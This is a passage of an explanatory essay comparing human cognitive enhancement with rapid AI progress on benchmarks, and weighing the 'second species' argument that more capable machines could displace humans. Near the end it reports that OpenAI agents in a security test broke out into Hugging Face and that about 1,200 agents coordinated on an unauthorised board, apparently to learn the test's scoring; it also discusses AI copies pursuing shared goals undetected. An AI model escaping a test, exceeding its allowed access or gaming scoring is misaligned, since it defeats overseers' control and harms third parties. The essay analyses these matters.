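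At 7 points a round, five rounds would add about 35 points, but the real gain would be smaller because selection uses up some of the variation it works on. The score also becomes less accurate, because it often relies on markers near the variants that matter, and each round of reproduction can separate the markers from the variants. But even 30 points would put an average child in about the top 2% of people today.

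The method needs human stem cells that can repeatedly become healthy eggs and sperm without accumulating damage. In 2016, Japanese researchers reported making eggs from the skin cells of mice and raising fertile pups from them. Human cells have proved harder. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University moved the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and fertilised 82 of them, but fewer than one in ten developed for six days, and the chromosomes were abnormal. The startup Conception is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs, according to City News Service. No child is known to have been born from an egg or sperm cell grown from stem cells.

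### Editing genes

Selection can only use variants the parents already have. Germline editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change, could add others. The usual tool is CRISPR, in which a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had targeted a single gene, and the edits didn't reproduce the natural variant that gives some people resistance. Different cells in the same embryo also seem to have received different changes. In 2025 two US startups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced research into embryo editing, with the stated aim of preventing disease. No one is known to have been born with genes edited to raise intelligence, and many countries forbid heritable editing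 for any purpose.

Intelligence is a much harder target than HIV because it depends on thousands of variants. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 15 points would require 75 edits. If each edit had a 99% chance of being harmless, the chance that all 75 were harmless would be 0.99⁷⁵, or 47%. Large numbers of edits are possible in animals. The company eGenesis reported in 2023 that it had made pigs with 69 edits so that their kidneys could be transplanted into primates. Because it edited cells in a dish and then cloned them, it could discard the failures. Of the 69 edits, 59 disabled copies of the same kind of virus.

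Gene editing also requires knowing exactly which variants to change. An association study usually identifies a stretch of DNA in which many neighbouring variants are inherited together, and only one of them may affect the brain. Changing the wrong one achieves nothing. Embryo selection largely avoids this problem because an embryo inherits the whole stretch.

### How far can breeders extrapolate?

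Enthusiasts sometimes add up the effects of every favourable genetic variant and predict people far more intelligent than any genius in history. A simplified model shows how they arrive at such predictions and why the predictions are unreliable. Suppose 10,000 variants affect IQ, half of the copies in the population are favourable, and each favourable copy adds 0.15 points. Everyone has 20,000 copies, of which about 10,000 are favourable, with a standard deviation of only about 71 copies, or 10.6 points. Someone with all 20,000 favourable copies would have an IQ 1,500 points above average, which is about 141 standard deviations.

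An IQ of 1,600 is meaningless, because IQ ranks people against each other and nobody would rank there. The model also assumes that each variant has the same effect regardless of which others a person carries. This works fairly well in the range that researchers can observe. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that prediction remained linear out to three standard deviations in polygenic score, where people averaged one to two standard deviations above the mean in cognitive and educational outcomes. But three standard deviations is about 212 extra copies in the model, out of a possible 10,000, and no one has ever observed a person with even 1,000.

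Farm animals provide the best evidence that selection can push a trait well beyond its existing range. *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (Zuidhof et al., 2014) compared chickens bred in three different periods and raised on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 type weighed 0.9 kg and the 2005 type weighed 4.2 kg. So a trait that depends on many genes can change enormously within fifty years, and intelligence might too. But fast-growing chickens are also prone to lameness and heart failure. Breeders could see such problems and select against them in the next generation, whereas a laboratory that bred five human generations in a dish would not see them until the last generation had grown up.

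The same variant often influences several traits, and ASRM warns that choosing for one trait could unintentionally change others. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring for small changes. Children with higher values on one commercial score had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and no more autistic traits than children with lower values. But those children had ordinary combinations of genes, so the finding is weak evidence about combinations that have never existed.

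### Implants, altered animals and organoids

Brain implants could in principle help people who are already adults. In January 2024, Neuralink put its first implant into a person, a paralysed man who learned to move a computer cursor by thinking. Such devices restore abilities lost to injury or disease. Some researchers have also tried to improve memory. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded the brain activity that accompanied successful recall in epilepsy patients, then stimulated the patients' brains with the same patterns. The patients' memory scores rose by about a third. No implant has yet raised a healthy person's general intelligence.

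A fast connection to an AI system wouldn't get around this if people take in and act on only about ten bits a second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, because the bottleneck would be in the brain. The AI would also be doing most of the thinking, so the gain would count mainly if we measure the intelligence of people together with their tools.

Other researchers have put genes found only in humans into animals, mostly to learn how the human brain evolved. One such gene, ARHGAP11B, appeared after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. It makes certain stem cells in the growing brain divide more, producing more neurons. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex in the fetal marmoset* (Heide et al., 2020) describes an experiment that added the gene to marmosets, small monkeys with smooth brains. The fetuses developed a larger, folded cortex. The researchers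 ended the pregnancies at about 100 days, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved. Another group of human genes, NOTCH2NL, also keeps stem cells dividing for longer. An animal that received such genes might become more intelligent than others of its species, but copying human genes offers no obvious way to exceed human intelligence.

Brain organoids are clumps of human brain tissue, usually a few millimetres across, that scientists grow from stem cells. They have no blood supply of their own, so cells in the middle die when the clump gets too large. Kagan and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, connected about 800,000 neurons in a flat culture to the video game Pong, and the neurons got somewhat better at keeping the ball in play. Other neuroscientists objected to the word "sentience" in the title. These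 cultures have no body and none of the organisation that a brain acquires as it develops. Those limitations evidently matter more than the number of neurons, since a honeybee has about a million and can find its way home from several kilometres away.

### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation means running a working copy of a particular brain on a computer. The usual plan is to preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, trace every neuron and connection, and simulate the result.

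*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps a fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and over 50 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 620,000 times as many. Also in 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues published images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1,400 terabytes. A brain of 1,350 cm³ is 1.35 million times as large, so images of all of it at that resolution would take up nearly two billion terabytes.

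Storage and scanning will probably get cheaper. The harder problem is that a wiring map leaves out much of what a neuron does. It shows which cells connect and roughly how many connections they have, but not how strongly each connection acts at a given moment, how quickly each cell responds or how experience changes it. It also doesn't show the chemicals that spread through brain tissue and change how whole circuits behave, as happens when an animal becomes hungry or afraid.

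Details beyond a brain's wiring can matter a lot. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but no one has yet built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. Still, some behaviour seems to follow from wiring alone. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) treated all the neurons in the fly map as simple, nearly identical units, yet correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. A useful emulation may therefore need less detail than a perfect one, but nobody knows how much less.

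An accurate brain emulation would start out no more intelligent than the original, but it could become a successor by running faster or making many copies of itself. Engineers could then experiment on it in ways that no one could on a living brain, and by that stage it would be improving at the pace of software rather than biology.

### When would enhanced people be another species?

Selection wouldn't create a new species in Ernst Mayr's sense, because it uses variants that people already carry, so the people it produced could still have children with everyone else. Neanderthals and modern humans could still interbreed after roughly half a million years of separation, or about 20,000 generations. Large changes to the chromosomes might create a barrier much sooner. For example, people given new genes on an extra pair of chromosomes might struggle to have healthy children with people who didn't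 have the extra pair.

The looser sense of species, a distinct kind that persists through generations, is easier to satisfy, but something must still keep the two groups apart. Suppose a woman has 30 extra IQ points from favourable variants and has children with an unenhanced man. On average, the children inherit half the advantage, 15 points, and if they also choose unenhanced partners, the grandchildren inherit 7.5. The enhanced group would last only if its members mostly had children with one another or enhanced every new generation. Wealth could partly separate the groups, since a full cycle of screening and selection costs between $50,000 and $200,000, according to City News Service. But rich people could still have fertile children with partners outside their circle, and prices usually fall.

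### Decades against months

AI is improving much faster than embryo selection could improve humans. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, compared the two when he announced Vitruvian: "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." A child from an embryo chosen in 2026 will be 25 in 2051. If training a new AI model takes three months, developers could train a hundred models in succession in those 25 years, using what they learned from each one to build the next. Breeding several generations in a dish would shorten the wait between rounds of selection, but the final embryo would still need about 20 years to become an adult who could do research.

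Biology could catch up if progress in AI stopped well short of the human level, or if people chose to stop it. Otherwise, enhanced people would probably arrive too late to keep humans ahead of machines. They might also widen the gap. Shulman and Bostrom describe human ability as a major input to scientific progress, and some of the brightest enhanced people would presumably work on AI.

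## Are machines already more intelligent than people?

Noah Smith, who writes mainly about economics, argues in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) that humans are no longer the most intelligent, or soon won't be, "in any meaningful functional sense of the word". He points out that AI can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solve open mathematical problems and get A's in graduate classes, while most people can do none of these. In his view, AI can be more intelligent than people without thinking as they do, just as a submarine can go faster than a fish without paddling fins.

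On 2 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further than Smith had in February. According to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026), he told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI had trailed the best scientists at the start of the year and was now "mostly smarter than them". Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* quotes his weaker claim about office work, that AI could mostly do "a lot of parts" of white-collar jobs. A year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI will be smarter than humans*, he had credited GPT-5 only with "very small but real scientific breakthroughs".

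Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, treats Altman's remark as marketing and recalls that people routinely mocked OpenAI for advertising GPT-5 as having PhD-level intelligence. Altman had a commercial interest in making the claim, because OpenAI announced deals with Abu Dhabi's state oil company and the technology group G42 at the same event. His interest is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Landymore concedes that OpenAI's recent work in mathematics has "sort of" made the PhD-level claim come true.

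Smith compares AI with most people, and Altman compares it with the best scientists. Humanity working together and people using AI are both harder for AI to outperform.

### Exams and unfamiliar games

Smith's comparison is hard to dispute on exam questions. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand specialists. One asks for a translation of an ancient Palmyrene inscription, and another is about the tendons of hummingbirds. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, and each has a short answer that a computer can mark. The best models scored below 10% at launch. By November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, and it has since released newer models. A typical person would get almost nothing right, and a specialist would do well in only one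 field.

High scores on this exam are hard to interpret because some of the official answers are wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, found in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the chemistry and biology questions it checked. If all of those answers were wrong, a student who answered every one of these questions correctly would score only about 71% on them.

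An exam also rewards stored knowledge, whereas Chollet defines intelligence as learning efficiently. In March 2026 his organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, released a test of this called ARC-AGI-3, which consists of simple games on a coloured grid, with no instructions. A player has to press buttons, see what changes, work out the goal and then reach it, over several levels that get harder. The score depends on efficiency as well as success, so an agent that finishes a level in 200 moves where people need 20 loses most of the credit. ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game, though this doesn't mean each person solves them all.

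When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game, controls how much of the earlier play it still sees, and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which let it use features OpenAI had designed for managing a long record of past moves.

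The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with Claude or with the models from March, while the higher figure is better evidence of what Astra can do with its maker's equipment. Both seem fair to compare with the scores of people, who play with whatever memory they have. But the 37-point gap shows how much Astra's score depends on how past experience is handled. Smith admits a similar weakness when he says that AI still lacks long-term memory and can't learn on the fly, though he expects developers to solve both problems.

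ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is as generally intelligent as a person. But it is hard to argue that current AI can only repeat what it has read, because a system that scores 62.7% on games it has never seen is learning something while it plays. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, though, which would make the test less unfamiliar to the models than to a human beginner.

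### A test for mathematicians

Testing Altman's comparison requires problems that even most experts cannot solve. The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath from unpublished problems whose answers are exact numbers or other mathematical objects, so a computer can mark them and guessing is very unlikely to succeed. Its hardest section, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks. They cover many branches of mathematics, and probably no single mathematician could solve them all.

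When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three of the 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%. QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) adds that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

These two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch replaced Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers were wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, so faulty answers can't account for a score of 5%. OpenAI's involvement is a better reason for caution, because it helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems.

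A high score shows that Astra can find answers to questions that mathematicians have already posed and solved. Great mathematicians can also prove their answers and tell which questions are worth asking. The score measures neither ability, since the questions are supplied and only the answers are marked.

### How long can a machine work alone?

Most exam questions are short, whereas a scientist's projects last for months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate. METR pays skilled people to do a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that the model succeeds is

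P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^s)

where t is the time that the task takes a person, and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. It says nothing about how long the model itself works. A model with a horizon of an hour might finish an hour's human work in five minutes.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
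| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon has doubled about every six and a half months since 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months, depending on who does the calculation.

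METR now regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Its collection has few tasks that long, so the test is too easy for the best models. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for the model. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, one extra success or failure can move the estimate by many hours.

Even if a model's 50% horizon is measured accurately, the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, on an earlier version of the tests, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. With those two numbers, the formula gives an s of about 0.58 and a 95% horizon of about two minutes. That last estimate relies heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks when mistakes are serious enough to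 require higher reliability.

How much a model's reliability matters depends on whether someone can check its work. If a programmer can easily test each attempt, a model with a 50% chance of success will succeed at least once in three independent attempts 87.5% of the time. If a project has five stages and nobody can check them until the end, a model with a 50% chance of success at each stage has about a 3% chance of completing the whole project, compared with 33% for a model with an 80% chance at each stage.

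The 80% horizon is rising too. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that it doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, the roughly elevenfold gap between Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons represents a little over a year of progress. So although the gap is good evidence about what models can do unsupervised today, it gives little reason to think people will keep the advantage for long.

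METR's tasks are also better defined than most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, and METR times people who have no inside knowledge of the project. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, by Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

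### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's best evidence for Altman's claim is new mathematics. In September 2026 it said an unreleased model had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question is whether a smoothly flowing fluid in three dimensions can ever develop a point where the equations break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one before. Altman said in Abu Dhabi that 10,000 copies of the model had worked on the problem for about four days, with no hierarchy among them.

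In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the one before.

A Lean proof that passes is almost certainly free of logical errors, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime, because there are no such numbers. A similar slip in a long definition could make a deep theorem trivial. If a result has no Lean proof, mathematicians have to read the argument, and OpenAI acknowledges that such results could contain errors.

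Outside mathematicians have barely begun to check the results. The National wrote on 2 November that it couldn't immediately verify the claim about the Millennium problem. 24tv.ua's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу*, a summary of Landymore's article, reports that one researcher accused OpenAI of unfairly using his work. It also reports that leading mathematicians objected to having to check hundreds of machine-written papers for nothing, and that the written explanations are so convoluted that they could take years to understand.

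Delays like this are also normal for human work. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. After four years the referees were 99% certain it was correct, and Hales didn't complete a fully computer-checked version until 2014. The Clay Institute's rules require at least two years between publication and any prize, so the Navier–Stokes claim can't win one before late 2028.

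If the proof holds up, the model will have outdone humanity's collective effort on one problem, not just the best individual expert. Mathematicians had worked on the question for decades, sharing everything they learned, without answering it, though the model also learned from what they wrote. But humanity together also designs vaccines, runs courts and keeps the power on, and the machines need that power. Altman gave "atoms are still atoms" as the reason energy was his biggest challenge.

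The complaint about tangled explanations matters because mathematicians want a proof to show them why something is true, so that they can use the idea elsewhere. A correct proof that nobody understands settles the question but adds little to what people know. It is less clear whether this counts against the machine's intelligence, since an excellent mathematician can be a poor teacher.

### Research that the original authors rejected

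Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a proof is either valid or not. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research, where success is harder to define. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two projects meant for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The projects were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers judged the two results and rejected both.

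Writing code and running experiments no longer held the agents back, but they struggled to produce research that specialists in the question would accept. This fits Pachocki's point that easily measured abilities improve fastest, since only an expert can judge whether an experiment answers an interesting question.

But two cases are very few, and people who have spent months on a question may judge a different approach too harshly. A fairer test would mix the AI's papers with human ones and not tell the judges which were which. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got similar results, so the failure wasn't unique to Claude. Both models are older than Astra. If Astra or its successors pass a larger, blind version of this test, Altman's claim will be much stronger. Until then, "mostly smarter" than the best scientists fairly describes AI at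 solving hard problems that someone else has stated, but not at research as a whole.

### What people still add

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave in October. Within minutes, GPT designed an experiment, wrote and ran the code, and reported the results, which would once have taken a week. Hinton still relied on his decades of experience to choose the idea, decide which direction to pursue and work out what the results meant.

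Hinton with GPT is clearly a better researcher than Hinton alone, and he seems to be better than GPT alone too. As long as that is true of people like him, people using AI remain ahead of AI on its own. OpenAI's figure for human intervention suggests the same, since the agents completed many of those longer tasks only because someone stepped in.

Chess shows how such an advantage can end. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which players used computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, largely because the amateurs were better at deciding when to trust which program. Chess programs later became so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing at normal playing speeds, and overruling the program usually makes the move worse. Research is far more varied than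 chess, so people may remain useful in it for much longer. But they will keep their advantage by the fourth yardstick only while their corrections are better than the machine's own.

### What text leaves out

Hinton also thinks machines lag behind people in some abilities. HeadTopics' *Geoffrey Hinton warnt vor KI-Crash* summarises an interview with the Austrian newspaper *Die Presse*, in which he described AI as outstanding at mathematical problems but weak at spatial thinking. Spatial thinking includes picturing how to turn a sofa to get it round a corner in a staircase. The summary also lists general knowledge as a weakness, which is odd, because language models can supply far more facts than any person. He may have meant the practical common sense that people rarely write down.

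The weakness can't extend to all spatial tasks, since Astra plays the grid-based games in ARC-AGI-3 well. But moving shapes around a flat grid is much simpler than dealing with solid objects that bend, slip or block one another. Hinton added that he would have no chance against the chess program Stockfish, so on his account people and machines are each better at some things.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the weakness comes from the way language models learn. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), the French magazine *Alliancy* quotes him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He often supports this with a calculation. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That makes

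16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

which is about as much data as the text that trains a large language model, and which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child has learned from it how objects fall, break and fit together, and little of that is in the text. LeCun therefore wants systems that learn from video to predict what will happen next in the world, in outline rather than in every detail.

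The calculation shows that vision supplies a great deal of data, but a child may not use most of it. At Zheng and Meister's rate of ten bits a second, the same child would have absorbed only about 70 megabytes, though the true amount is probably between the two estimates. A smaller amount would mean that the child learns even more efficiently, which would favour people on Chollet's definition. It would also weaken LeCun's claim that machines need to see as much as children do.

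LeCun objects only to the method, and has repeatedly said that machines will eventually surpass people in every field. Many leading models now also learn from images and video, so the term "language model" describes them less well than it used to.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that Astra is artificial general intelligence, according to *AGI has arrived* (2026) in the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*. He has argued for many years that neural networks perform well on problems similar to their training examples but fail unpredictably on less similar ones, and that reliable reasoning will require combining them with systems that follow explicit rules. The gap between 50% and 80% reliability supports his complaint about unpredictable failure. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 count against the stronger claim that these systems can't cope with novelty, since its games are designed to be unfamiliar.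 Lean partly supports his remedy, because it is the kind of rule-following system he wants to combine with neural networks.

### When, and what exactly?

Forecasts for human-level AI range from 2028 to the middle of the century. They often concern different events:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a conversation test and a language puzzle test, does well in school mathematics and explores an old video game | August 2028 |
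| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes a two-hour conversation test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. As of July 2026, the date of these figures, about 1,800 people had forecast the first event and 1,900 the second. The two groups probably overlap a good deal, so most of the four-year gap between their answers must come from how the events are defined. The second event requires a robot with nimble fingers, which has little to do with whether AI can outthink a scientist. The first is based on the Loebner Prize, a conversation contest that last ran in 2019, so a capable enough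 system might exist for years before anyone arranged a suitable test.

Some of the delay in the Forecasting Research Institute's figures comes from the word "every". If AI had a 90% chance of outperforming most professionals in each of ten occupations by 2035, and the chances were independent, the probability that it had done so in all ten would be only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. In reality, progress in one occupation makes progress in others more likely, but the requirement still isn't met until AI succeeds in the occupation that takes it longest.

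The 2047 and 2050 dates are also conditional on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that such AI exists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute first asked how likely that was, and the experts' median answer was 80%. Their median date if it does happen is 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and the overall chance passes 50% only after that.

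The superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about world events, answered the same question as the experts, and the two groups differed by only three years. This suggests that disagreement comes mainly from differing definitions, but Hinton is a clear exception. Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* reports that Hinton, who is 78, expects to live to see AI surpass people in practically all mental abilities. The headline of Krone's *KI-Pionier*, an article about his lecture in Vienna, puts this only ten years away. Hinton's target is more demanding than the institute's, yet his date is more than a decade earlier, so he and the panel must disagree about the pace of progress.

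The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, avoids part of the problem by treating three milestones separately: an AI that could replace every programmer at an AI company, one that matches the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence. The first could arrive well before the others. The group's forecasts rely partly on time horizons, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* are currently doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

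This method's forecasts are sensitive to its assumptions. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. The horizon would reach a working year in July 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in April 2030 if each takes seven. Both dates assume that the trend continues, that 16 hours was the right starting point and that a 50% success rate is good enough. Requiring an 80% success rate would add a little over a year at the four-month pace if the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stayed as wide as it was for Claude Opus 4.5.

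The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. The results could still make progress look greater than it is, because no benchmark measures the remaining tasks well. Few of the experts who expected slow progress on FrontierMath would have been surprised to hear that a machine had solved the problems but still couldn't get its own research accepted.

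## Would a more intelligent species displace humans?

Machines that overtake people in most kinds of thinking would not necessarily replace humans as the most powerful species. People who expect them to do so usually point to the other apes. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people decide to do. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, poaching and farming had cut the number of mountain gorillas to about 250 by the early 1980s. That number has since more than doubled, largely because people paid for rangers and vets.

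The AI researcher Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem". In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he asks whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes much more intelligent machines. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by chance about 10 million years ago, according to an article in the Taipei Times (2024), whereas people would be creating more intelligent machines deliberately.

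Russell's problem is a question, and the "second species" argument is one answer to it. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out a version in numbered steps. In outline:

1. Humans control the fate of the other apes.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. People will create machines that are more intelligent than humans.
4. So those machines will control the fate of humans.

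In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith gives a shorter version of the argument, in which advanced AI would be like a second species more powerful than humans, and "that's scary". He considers this the most succinct argument for AI risk but "very far from airtight". Its premise is that the machines would be more powerful, whereas in the longer version their power is meant to follow from their intelligence.

### From one case to a rule

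Premise 1 is probably true. People have never managed to get rid of rats or mosquitoes, but when people and gorillas want the same land, people usually get it.

Premise 2 applies to machines only if it holds as a general rule, and it doesn't hold among animals. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, as Carlsmith noted in his 2021 report, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Elephants don't control what happens to moths either. Defenders of the argument can reply that intelligence brings control only above some threshold, perhaps the point at which a species can accumulate technology. That fits the animal examples, but humans are already above the threshold. People could study a rival and prepare for it, whereas gorillas can't find out that someone plans to clear their forest, let alone organise against it. The fate of the apes is therefore weak evidence about a contest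 in which both sides have technology.

Premise 3 has to refer to machines that pursue goals, because a program that only answered questions could be more intelligent than any human and still control nothing. But companies already sell AI agents that make plans and carry them out, so this condition offers humans little protection.

### Why the most intelligent people don't rule

Among humans, greater intelligence often does not come with greater power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, a definition close to Legg and Hutter's. Someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power instead of intelligence.

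His original definition of intelligence makes premise 2 almost a tautology, but then a machine's success in mathematics is poor evidence that it is intelligent. Under a narrower definition that covers science and reasoning, machines are clearly becoming more intelligent. But as Patel says, "The physicists are not running the world," so it no longer follows that these machines will be powerful.

Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. He thinks intelligence is more closely linked to power in whole societies than in individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

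This is a good objection to stories about a lone genius machine, but it doesn't mean humanity is secure. A president needs authority because one person can do very little without soldiers, officials and engineers. An AI system that ran as thousands of copies could do much of their work itself, and it wouldn't have to win the copies' loyalty. A reader who replied to Patel similarly argued that near-identical copies could pursue shared goals in ways people would find hard to prevent or even detect. Differences in intelligence among human adults are also small compared with the difference between humans and chimpanzees, so they may be a poor guide to the effects of a much larger gap.

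### Einstein's cat

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, imagines Einstein trying to get a cat into a carrier. If the cat refuses, Einstein has to use force, and the cat may resist successfully. Stephen Hawking, who was paralysed, would have had to persuade the cat, and no knowledge of cats would have been enough. Cegłowski thinks an AI on a server would start out in Hawking's position, because it would have to persuade people to act for it. He also mentions that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the country's emus in the 1930s.

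These examples show that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee obedience, but they are weaker evidence about who has control in the long run. Einstein could leave food in the carrier or ask a vet for a sedative, and he also decides whether the cat has kittens. When the soldiers failed, the Australian authorities paid bounties for dead emus, and hunters claimed about 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

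Physical strength matters in much the same way. A tiger can kill a person, but only about 5,500 tigers remain in the wild, in places that people have left to them.

The comparison with Hawking has also become less apt since 2016, because developers now give AI agents access to computers and the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to stay inside a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The incident shows that agents can cooperate in large numbers and act on the world without first persuading anyone. It isn't evidence that they wish to rule people, because METR thought the main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

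### If culture and numbers are what count

Human dominance may rest less on individual brains than on culture, as Henrich argues. According to Carlsmith, a single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If Henrich is right, a machine would have to outdo humanity's collective intelligence to displace humans.

Machines have large advantages here too. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, but copying a program takes only minutes. OpenAI ran 10,000 copies on the Navier–Stokes problem for about four days, which is as much work as one copy could have done in 110 years. Copies can also share what they learn. If a model's weights take up a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits), a link that carries 100 gigabits a second can transfer them in 80 seconds, while a person who absorbed 10 bits a second would need about 25,000 years to take in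 as much. Toddlers were furthest ahead of chimpanzees at learning by copying others, and software can copy itself without mistakes.

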